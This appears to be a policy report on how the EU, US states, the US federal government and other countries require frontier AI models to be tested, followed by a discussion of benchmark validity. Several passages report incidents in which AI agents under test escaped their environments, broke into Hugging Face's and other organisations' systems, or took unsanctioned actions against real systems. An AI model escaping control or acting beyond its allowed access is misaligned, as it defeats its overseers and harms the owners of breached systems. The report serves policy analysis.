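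### Harmful manipulation as a test case

Harmful manipulation is a useful case because developers must test for it, yet it depends on how people respond. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect.

A developer preparing to release a new model could ask it to write political arguments and have another model grade them, or let it talk to simulated voters. Both would be capability tests and resemble methods on the Code's list. In a human-interaction evaluation, the developer would instead recruit several thousand people, have some discuss a policy with the model and others talk to it about cooking, and compare how their opinions of the policy changed. An uplift study might compare leaflets by campaigners who used the model with leaflets by those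 who did not, but the researchers would still need readers to find out which ones worked.

No measure explicitly requires the developer to recruit human participants. The best argument that the developer must do so is based on the quality standard, which requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. Researchers usually measure persuasion by testing it on people. An automated grader's score is weak evidence about human opinion unless someone has shown that the score predicts it, and showing that requires human participants.

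A developer could reply that the Code lists simulations as an acceptable method, that developers may choose whatever method is appropriate, and that it has documented how its simulation differs from real life. I think this reply could be valid in some cases, since a weak model may do so badly in simulation that a larger experiment is unnecessary. The argument for human participants is more convincing for a model that does well, but the text leaves room for dispute.

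An experiment with people would still cover only part of the risk. If the average participant's opinion moved by four points on a 100-point scale, the harm to an election would depend on how many voters talk to the model, whether opposing campaigns use it too, and whether the change lasts until polling day. These questions belong to the systemic-impact layer, and the developer can answer them in its risk estimate with scenarios and judgement.

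When a developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it uses the evidence from human participants to measure the model's capability. A developer might set a tier at "as persuasive as a trained campaigner", and it would need to test the model on an audience to find out whether the model had reached that tier. The participants would stand in for the targets of a future campaign. Their responses would show how persuasive the model can be when someone directs it to persuade, but they would show little about how it influences people who ask it for advice in ordinary use.

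The word "strategic" narrows the risk further. A companion app that keeps a lonely user talking by agreeing with everything she says may lead her to believe harmful things, even if nobody planned it. A developer could reasonably argue that this isn't strategic distortion. The harm would then come under public mental health, where the developer first decides whether it counts as systemic. Signatories must still report serious harm to mental health as an incident once it has happened.

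### The dispute over the list

The list of compulsory risks changed during drafting, and some well-known criticisms are of earlier versions. The November 2024 first draft named six risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response from the company that runs the main platform for sharing AI models, called this list narrow and partly speculative. It argued that the larger danger was accidental harm from immature or unsuitable commercial products on an unprecedented scale. Its examples included flawed AI-written code causing an outage like the one involving the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in 2024.

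Hugging Face also objected that the list followed the largest developers' own safety policies, which made agreement easier but left outsiders little say. It wanted independent researchers to direct the work on risks, with developers supplying information. The company had an interest in this, since it speaks for small and open developers who would find in-house testing expensive, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Hugging Face considered persuasion too dependent on context to evaluate meaningfully in a model alone, which is close to the point Weidinger and colleagues make.

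Samwald and colleagues' final text meets some of these objections. It now treats automated AI research as one of many capabilities that may contribute to risk, rather than as a risk in itself, much as Hugging Face had proposed. The examples that developers must consider include major accidents and critical infrastructure, and the possible sources of risk include unreliable performance and unsuitable use. But developers still do not have to assess accidental harm from ordinary products. The final text also drops large-scale discrimination from the list, although Hugging Face had thought it better grounded than most of the other items.

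In 2024 the company also criticized loss of control as "a speculative notion" without a clear definition. The category has been much harder to describe as speculative since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems. It is debatable whether the agents met the Code's definition, because people eventually contained them.

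MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found that developers had to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance and invasions of privacy, only as additional risks outside the main list. It also warned that developers had considerable room to decide whether a model had passed the threshold for large-scale election manipulation. That warning also applies to the final Code, because developers still define their own risk tiers.

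The chairs revised the text again in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. Later that month, several legislators who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They objected that the draft narrowed a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed, because it let developers decide whether to assess many risks to rights and democracy. They argued that a provider of an influential model might aid foreign interference, contribute to discrimination or restrict access to information, with serious consequences for Europe's economy and democracy.

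The final Code partly answers critics of the draft, which made rights entirely voluntary. Every signatory must now consider fundamental rights and society as a whole when it identifies risks. It must treat any of these risks that qualify as systemic in the same way as other identified risks, though it has some freedom over the acceptance criteria. A narrower criticism still applies, because a developer can avoid testing for discrimination by deciding that it isn't a systemic risk, which it can't do for cyberattacks.

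In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints without explaining each choice. They consider the connection to frontier capabilities the core of the law's definition of systemic risk, and they drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Because they feared that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, they asked the Commission to update it and to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

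This is a reasonable case for a short list, since a longer one would cost each provider more and leave evaluators less time for each risk. It doesn't explain why manipulation is on the list and discrimination is not. Weaker models can do both, recital 110 refers to both, and the harm from both depends heavily on who uses the model and where. The drafters could defend their selection by arguing that an attack on an election could be severe, but the Act did not require this choice. They also recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which would give critics a chance to reopen the question.

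### Signatories and enforcement

According to the European Commission, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers had signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow it.

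The duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The chairs had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

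The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received one, including several Chinese firms, according to a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

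Accidents during testing soon took up much of the Commission's attention. These included the attack on Hugging Face and three cases, found by Anthropic, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during evaluations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon about the questions and admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

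It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some specialists therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. When Hardwareluxx published the article, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

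Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that officials have also asked companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models already on the market, ECO reported. At a meeting with signatories in July, the AI Office discussed whether data on real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The published accounts of the requests do not mention persuasion experiments or discrimination, though the full questions are not public. Virkkunen told dpa that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity. Of the specified risks, cybersecurity is also the one developers can learn most about without recruiting users, so the early cases are unlikely to settle whether a simulated audience is enough to test for manipulation.

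## What the United States and other countries require

In December 2026, California was the only US state where a developer had to publish anything about catastrophic risk when it released a new model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's phases in from the same day. All three laws require developers to disclose how they assess a short list of very large harms, but none prescribes a test. The federal government tests some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would add compulsory checks.

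### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. The California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

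Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one regulatory template. The later two states therefore adopted both California's structure and its choice of harms.

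| State | Start date | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | The template for the other two |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail"; a state office may consider further reporting rules |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audit; machine-readable summaries of risk assessments |

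Illinois seems to require the reports that accompany new models from January 2027, because its General Assembly set no separate date for them. But the reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until a year later. The gap will probably cause little trouble, because large developers already need a framework in California.

Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to *United States*, a November 2026 survey of the rules by Tam, a lawyer.

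### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must produce a frontier AI framework and, for each new or substantially modified model, a transparency report. The framework covers ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using the company's own models internally. The transparency report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Smaller frontier developers must publish these facts too. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

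Publishing an assessment is different from running a prescribed test. A law prescribing a test might require the developer to recruit 100 biology students, give half of them the model, and withhold its release if that half got much further with a dangerous laboratory procedure than the other half. The developer and the public would know the method and the pass mark in advance.

Under the state laws, one developer might promise in its framework to ask every new model 300 virology questions and to call in outside experts if the model answers more than 80% correctly. Another might promise that a committee of its own scientists will review the available evidence. Both would then have to do what they promised and publish a summary. The first would break the law if it launched a model without asking the questions, while the second could comply without asking its model any virology questions, as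 long as its framework adequately described how it sets and assesses its thresholds.

The laws don't specify which results should stop a release. A framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the company sets the criteria. A company that released a model despite alarming results would violate the statute only if its own framework prohibited the release. All three states do prohibit a company from hiding the problem with materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

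The public may also not learn the results until the day of the launch, because the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. No state has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period in which outside researchers could check it. The developer may also omit material from the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the omissions as far as those concerns allow.

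The rule on outside evaluators is similarly weak. A developer must describe its approach to using them and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each model, but it does not have to give them access to any particular model. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently satisfy the disclosure duty by saying so. This might embarrass the company, but it would not be an offence unless its framework had promised to use them.

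The statutes also direct most of this work towards the capability layer. Developers use the thresholds in a framework to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They may run an uplift study or observe users to find out, but they don't have to. The only information the transparency report has to give about ordinary use is the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions. A company could list "help with writing, research and coding" without mentioning that many of its customers talk to the model about their marriages.

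California's legislators knew that companies study more than capabilities. In the law's findings, they referred to "internal research on their technologies' impacts" and wrote that access to information would help public trust. But the same finding then refers to information about frontier capabilities, and the law's operative sections don't require developers to publish research on how their products affect people unless it is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

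### What the Illinois audit adds

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor each year. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier-model safety and may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can impose strict conditions on the auditor's work, such as letting the auditor read documents only on its premises or restricting notes.

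The statute describes these as audits of a company's compliance with the section on frameworks and disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than the statute's description. If a framework promises 200 hours of red teaming before each launch, the auditor can examine the logs and find that the team did only 40. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised hours are enough. The auditor may recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes.

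This is still a real advance on California and New York, where, according to the law firm Akerman, there is not yet a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the product. The comparison is limited because an investor who dislikes a prospectus can refuse to buy the shares, but the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the model or read its transparency report.

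### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The required assessments concern only catastrophic risk, which the three states define in almost the same words. Under California's version, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm must be "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
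- It must arise "from a single incident".
- In that incident, the model must do one of three things. It may give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

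Suppose an AI agent working without supervision breaks into a chemical plant's control system and opens a valve, and the escaping gas seriously injures 60 people. The definition covers this case because a single incident caused more than 50 casualties and an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list. A developer that could foresee a material risk of such an event would have to deal with it under its framework before it happened.

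Now suppose that a chatbot repeatedly tells people that two common medicines are safe to take together when they are not. Over a year, 6,000 users follow the advice and are seriously injured. That is a hundred times as many injured people, but the definition does not cover this case, because each person was hurt in a separate incident and giving bad medical advice is not one of the listed acts. A lawyer might argue that the faulty version of the model was a single incident, since the statute doesn't define "incident", but giving bad medical advice would still not be a listed act.

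The list of acts also excludes some sudden disasters. If a factory manager relied on the same chatbot's advice about ventilation and 60 workers collapsed during one shift, the harm would involve enough casualties in a single incident. But it would still fall outside the definition, because the model would have given ordinary bad advice to a person who acted on it.

Separate harms are harder to classify when the act that causes them is on the list. An unsupervised agent might trick 20,000 people out of $60,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is a listed act, and the definition of property includes intangible property. Classifying this as a catastrophic risk depends on whether the whole fraud counts as one incident or 20,000. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison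 of California's incident rules with the EU's by Gomez and colleagues, which found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that are individually below the threshold.

An attack can also fall outside the definition because a human directs it. The second kind of act must occur without human oversight, and a criminal gang that guides a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network arguably provides that oversight. The EU Code's cyber-offence category covers this sort of help. The Code also requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, whereas a model's deception of voters would not meet the American definition if it caused no deaths, serious injuries or property damage.

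Another exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk from a model repeating what is in a textbook, but not the risk from information available only from a rival's chatbot. This exclusion gives developers a reason to run uplift studies, although they could instead search the literature and the web.

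### Disclosure as a way of gathering evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest argument for California's approach. It calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma", which SB 53 is meant to ease by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and it gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims.

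How well this approach works will depend on choices California is still making, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports. Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that the state needs a stronger evaluation system and must receive enough information about serious incidents. Two of the co-authors now work at institutions the group discusses, one at Anthropic and the other at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law.

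The argument is less persuasive for harms outside the definition, because SB 53 will mostly produce evidence about risks that California had already decided to take seriously. If chatbots were making eating disorders worse among teenagers, the assessments that SB 53 requires probably wouldn't reveal it. A legislator who read only those assessments in 2028 would find material on weapons and cyberattacks, and might conclude that only these dangers had evidence behind them. Legislators can also turn to doctors, academics or reports under other statutes, and several states have separate laws on companion chatbots.

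The law's built-in review does little to correct this. By January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the required review covers who must comply but not which harms they must assess. In New York, by contrast, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report annually from 2028 and may recommend any change to the Act, according to the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026).

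California may soon require more than disclosure. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for legislation on 18 November 2026. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. Developers have no duty to follow these recommendations.

### Federal testing before release

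On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies can test certain models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

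A participating developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get it early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The wording quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) makes this access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

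According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order creates no formal obligation for developers. It also states that it is not intended to require licences or permits. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already voluntarily submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order adds a formal procedure and gives the intelligence agencies a larger role.

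Some commentators doubt that the scheme will stay voluntary. The blogger Zvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, calls it a licensing requirement in practice, because no leading developer could safely refuse. He also cites the argument that companies will need to take part to do business with the federal government. This prediction is about political pressure and has no basis in the order's legal terms, but a company that hopes for defence contracts would have good reason to cooperate.

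The secrecy is a more immediate problem. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, objects that researchers without security clearance could not know whether the model they are training is covered. He also questions what officials could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Neil Chilson, another critic whom Zvi quotes, points out that the order gives the government no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. Secrecy over the thresholds makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests are any good, though officials may have good reasons to hide test questions that describe how to attack a power grid.

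Unlike the state laws, the federal scheme lets public officials choose the test. But it covers only cyber capabilities, and the order doesn't provide for any study of how people use a model. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to millions of people could pass through the process without anyone testing its medical advice.

### The bills in Congress

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would have Congress set rules for frontier developers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June, would override some state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper (2026) warns that the override could cover the three frontier laws, while laws on companion chatbots and other rules on the use of AI after deployment would stay in force.

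In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Like the state laws, it would require a transparency report by the time of deployment. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). New York and Illinois set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

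The bill's most important addition is a system of licensed private verifiers. According to King, who supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, they would assess whether each of the very largest developers has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it properly. A federal verifier could therefore find a plan too weak, whereas an Illinois auditor can confirm that a company carried out its plan even if the plan is weak. King considers this better than writing technical standards into the statute, because verifiers can change their expectations as testing improves. Verifiers would still judge protection against catastrophic risk, so they could find a framework adequate even if it left out every harm to ordinary users.

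The bill might also make it harder for states to fill that gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the introduced version would bar new state obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring developers to publish studies of emotional dependence could be challenged under the bar on risk transparency obligations, although the bill preserves protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. In November, Trahan proposed instead making the federal rules a minimum and letting states keep more protective laws.

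The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Tam reports that other bipartisan proposals would require evaluations before deployment or ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

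### Testing and regulation elsewhere

The United Kingdom relies on government testing without a statutory duty on developers. Its AI Security Institute, a public research body, examines frontier models with the cooperation of the companies that build them. This testing can yield information that a published summary might not. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But because the institute depends on cooperation, it can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it can't block a release on its own authority.

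Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one and excluding the United States and China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

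The percentage gives only a rough picture, because the study can count a sentence in a national strategy as a provision, just like a detailed statutory duty. The study is a working paper whose data stop at the end of July 2026, and some countries are moving quickly. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are also preparing legislation.

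Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on businesses that buy or use AI, such as online platforms and supervised firms. Prohibitions concern what someone does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. These rules are closer to everyday use than the American frontier laws, and a hospital regulator may be better placed than a model developer to notice that staff trust a chatbot too much. But Schwab and colleagues point out that enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

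Countries without testing laws may benefit from tests done for the EU. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so a regulator in Nairobi or Santiago could learn something about the product sold there from evidence gathered to satisfy the EU Code. But the developer doesn't have to share that evidence. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum, because they have already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

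## Whether capability tests measure the risks that laws name

European and American testing laws lead developers mainly to test models for capabilities related to a few named dangers. Even for those dangers, the scores don't directly measure the risk. A score on 300 virology questions shows how well a model answered them, but the law is about whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. To infer that risk from the score, a developer has to make several assumptions, and researchers who study measurement have found that evaluators often leave them unstated and unchecked.

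### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain to computer scientists how psychologists, education researchers and political scientists assess it. Nobody can directly observe a person's social status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to choose something observable, such as income for social status, and assume how the two are related.

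In one of their examples, American healthcare providers use statistical models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needs. But Black patients have often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their past care cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black. The model could have underestimated Black patients' needs even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

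Reliability is a separate property: similar inputs should give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, although he was probably much the same teacher. A test can also be reliable but wrong, as the healthcare model would be if it gave the same patient the same misleading score every time. Reproducible results, which the EU Code requires, therefore do not show that a test measures the right thing.

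Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. A test may be good enough to help a developer choose between two versions of a model but too weak to justify releasing either.

### One legal risk, step by step

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a 2001 political science framework by Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, including the questions and scoring rules. The fourth level is the measurements themselves.

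The table applies these levels to a hypothetical test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. It adds a final row because the law requires a judgement about risk as well as a number.

| Level | In this example | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon, as in California's law | The legal phrase describes the help that would make an attack more likely |
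| Definition | How often the model solves laboratory problems that a virologist could solve and a biology graduate could not | Would-be attackers fail mainly because they lack this advice |
| Instrument | 300 multiple-choice questions, which a program marks | A model that picks the right answer from a list could also advise someone whose experiment has failed |
| Score | 84% | The questions represent the whole field, the model had not seen them in training, and the test drew out its full ability |
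| Legal judgement | The model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk | The developer's threshold of 80% marks the point at which the help becomes dangerous |

The assumption that attackers fail because they lack knowledge is hard to test. Some may lack money, materials or somewhere to work, and others may lack practical skill that no written advice can supply. If these are the main obstacles, a model could answer every question correctly and add little to the danger. The assumption that multiple-choice scores reflect how well a model helps in practice is easier to check. Someone whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from and may describe the problem badly. An uplift study with novices could show how much this matters.

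The result also depends on which law applies. The EU Code covers the risk that a model makes attacks easier or more damaging. A model might do that by patiently explaining basic techniques, and a test designed to detect the expert-level help named in California's law could miss this.

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks defined "stereotype" only broadly. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype, and they could reach different answers.

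Writing the definition down as a separate step lets more people challenge it. In one project, Wallach and colleagues wanted to count text that demeans social groups, and they began by listing language patterns that do so. The list left out calling disabled people "inspirational", and someone who knows the subject could point out that omission without reading any code. In the weapons example, a virologist or a police officer could dispute the claim about what stops attackers. The EU Code requires measurable risk tiers and the American states require descriptions of thresholds, but a developer could meet either requirement with little more than a test score and a cut-off, which would leave outsiders no definition to dispute.

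Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, and an evaluator could use all of them to check the weapons test:

- Face validity: do the results look plausible? A virologist would be suspicious if a small, old model beat the best new ones.
- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant parts of the concept and nothing else? Virology questions leave out bacteria and toxins.
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with those from other tests of the same concept that researchers have already validated?
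- Discriminant validity: do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? If the test ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may be measuring general knowledge.
- Predictive validity: do the scores predict anything outside the test, such as how far novices get in a laboratory with the model's help?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores fit what researchers already believe? A model that never saw biology papers in training should do worse.
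- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the test? Developers might make their models refuse all virology questions, which would hinder vaccine research.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Doubts about benchmarks are older than the testing laws. Raji and colleagues criticized general benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which later researchers cite for the point that the concepts behind such benchmarks are often underspecified. Weidinger and others were still calling for a proper science of evaluation in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025).

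Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search and an AI model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers claimed. The main results were:

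- 78.2% of the papers defined the concept they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 81.3% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

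Bean and colleagues give examples of how scores can mislead. Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Models also do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, so GSM8K has probably leaked into training data.

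The percentages are somewhat uncertain, because a second expert who reviewed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks published in specialised journals or released by companies without peer review. These may well include the most careful tests for weapons, so the review describes general practice in the field and can't show how good the best biosecurity tests are.

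For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on formatting, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two tests of the same concept should produce similar rankings, and should agree more than tests of different concepts.

Benchmarks described as measuring the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models very differently. Capability benchmarks gave more similar rankings, but the rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as well as they matched each other. Tests that shared a format also tended to give similar rankings. Whether an AI model had marked the answers predicted similar rankings better than whether the tests were described as measuring the same thing.

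BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. If a developer identified discrimination as a systemic risk under the EU Code and submitted this figure as its evidence, officials might learn more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

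Weak agreement between tests does not prove the tests are bad, because bias may be several different things, and a model can have one kind without the others. The analysis also did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests at once. The results seem fairly stable over time, since they held for models released before and after October 2024.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why general-purpose models are especially hard to test. If a bank trains a system to predict which borrowers will default, it can leave some old loans out of the training data and check the system's predictions against what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task like this, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues say the link between these abilities and performance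 on real tasks is often "quite tenuous". They recommend that laws target uses and effects instead of the technical features of AI systems.

A law that names a risk partly solves this problem, because helping with a biological weapon is at least a definite task. But evaluators still have no record of outcomes comparable to the bank's old loans. Biological attacks are rare, and no one can stage one to check whether test scores predict them.

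### How well public benchmarks cover the EU's risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks concern the 13 capabilities and nine propensities they took from the EU Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts classified a sample of 597, and the AI model that agreed best with the experts classified the rest. A question could count towards more than one capability or propensity.

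| Feature of a model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
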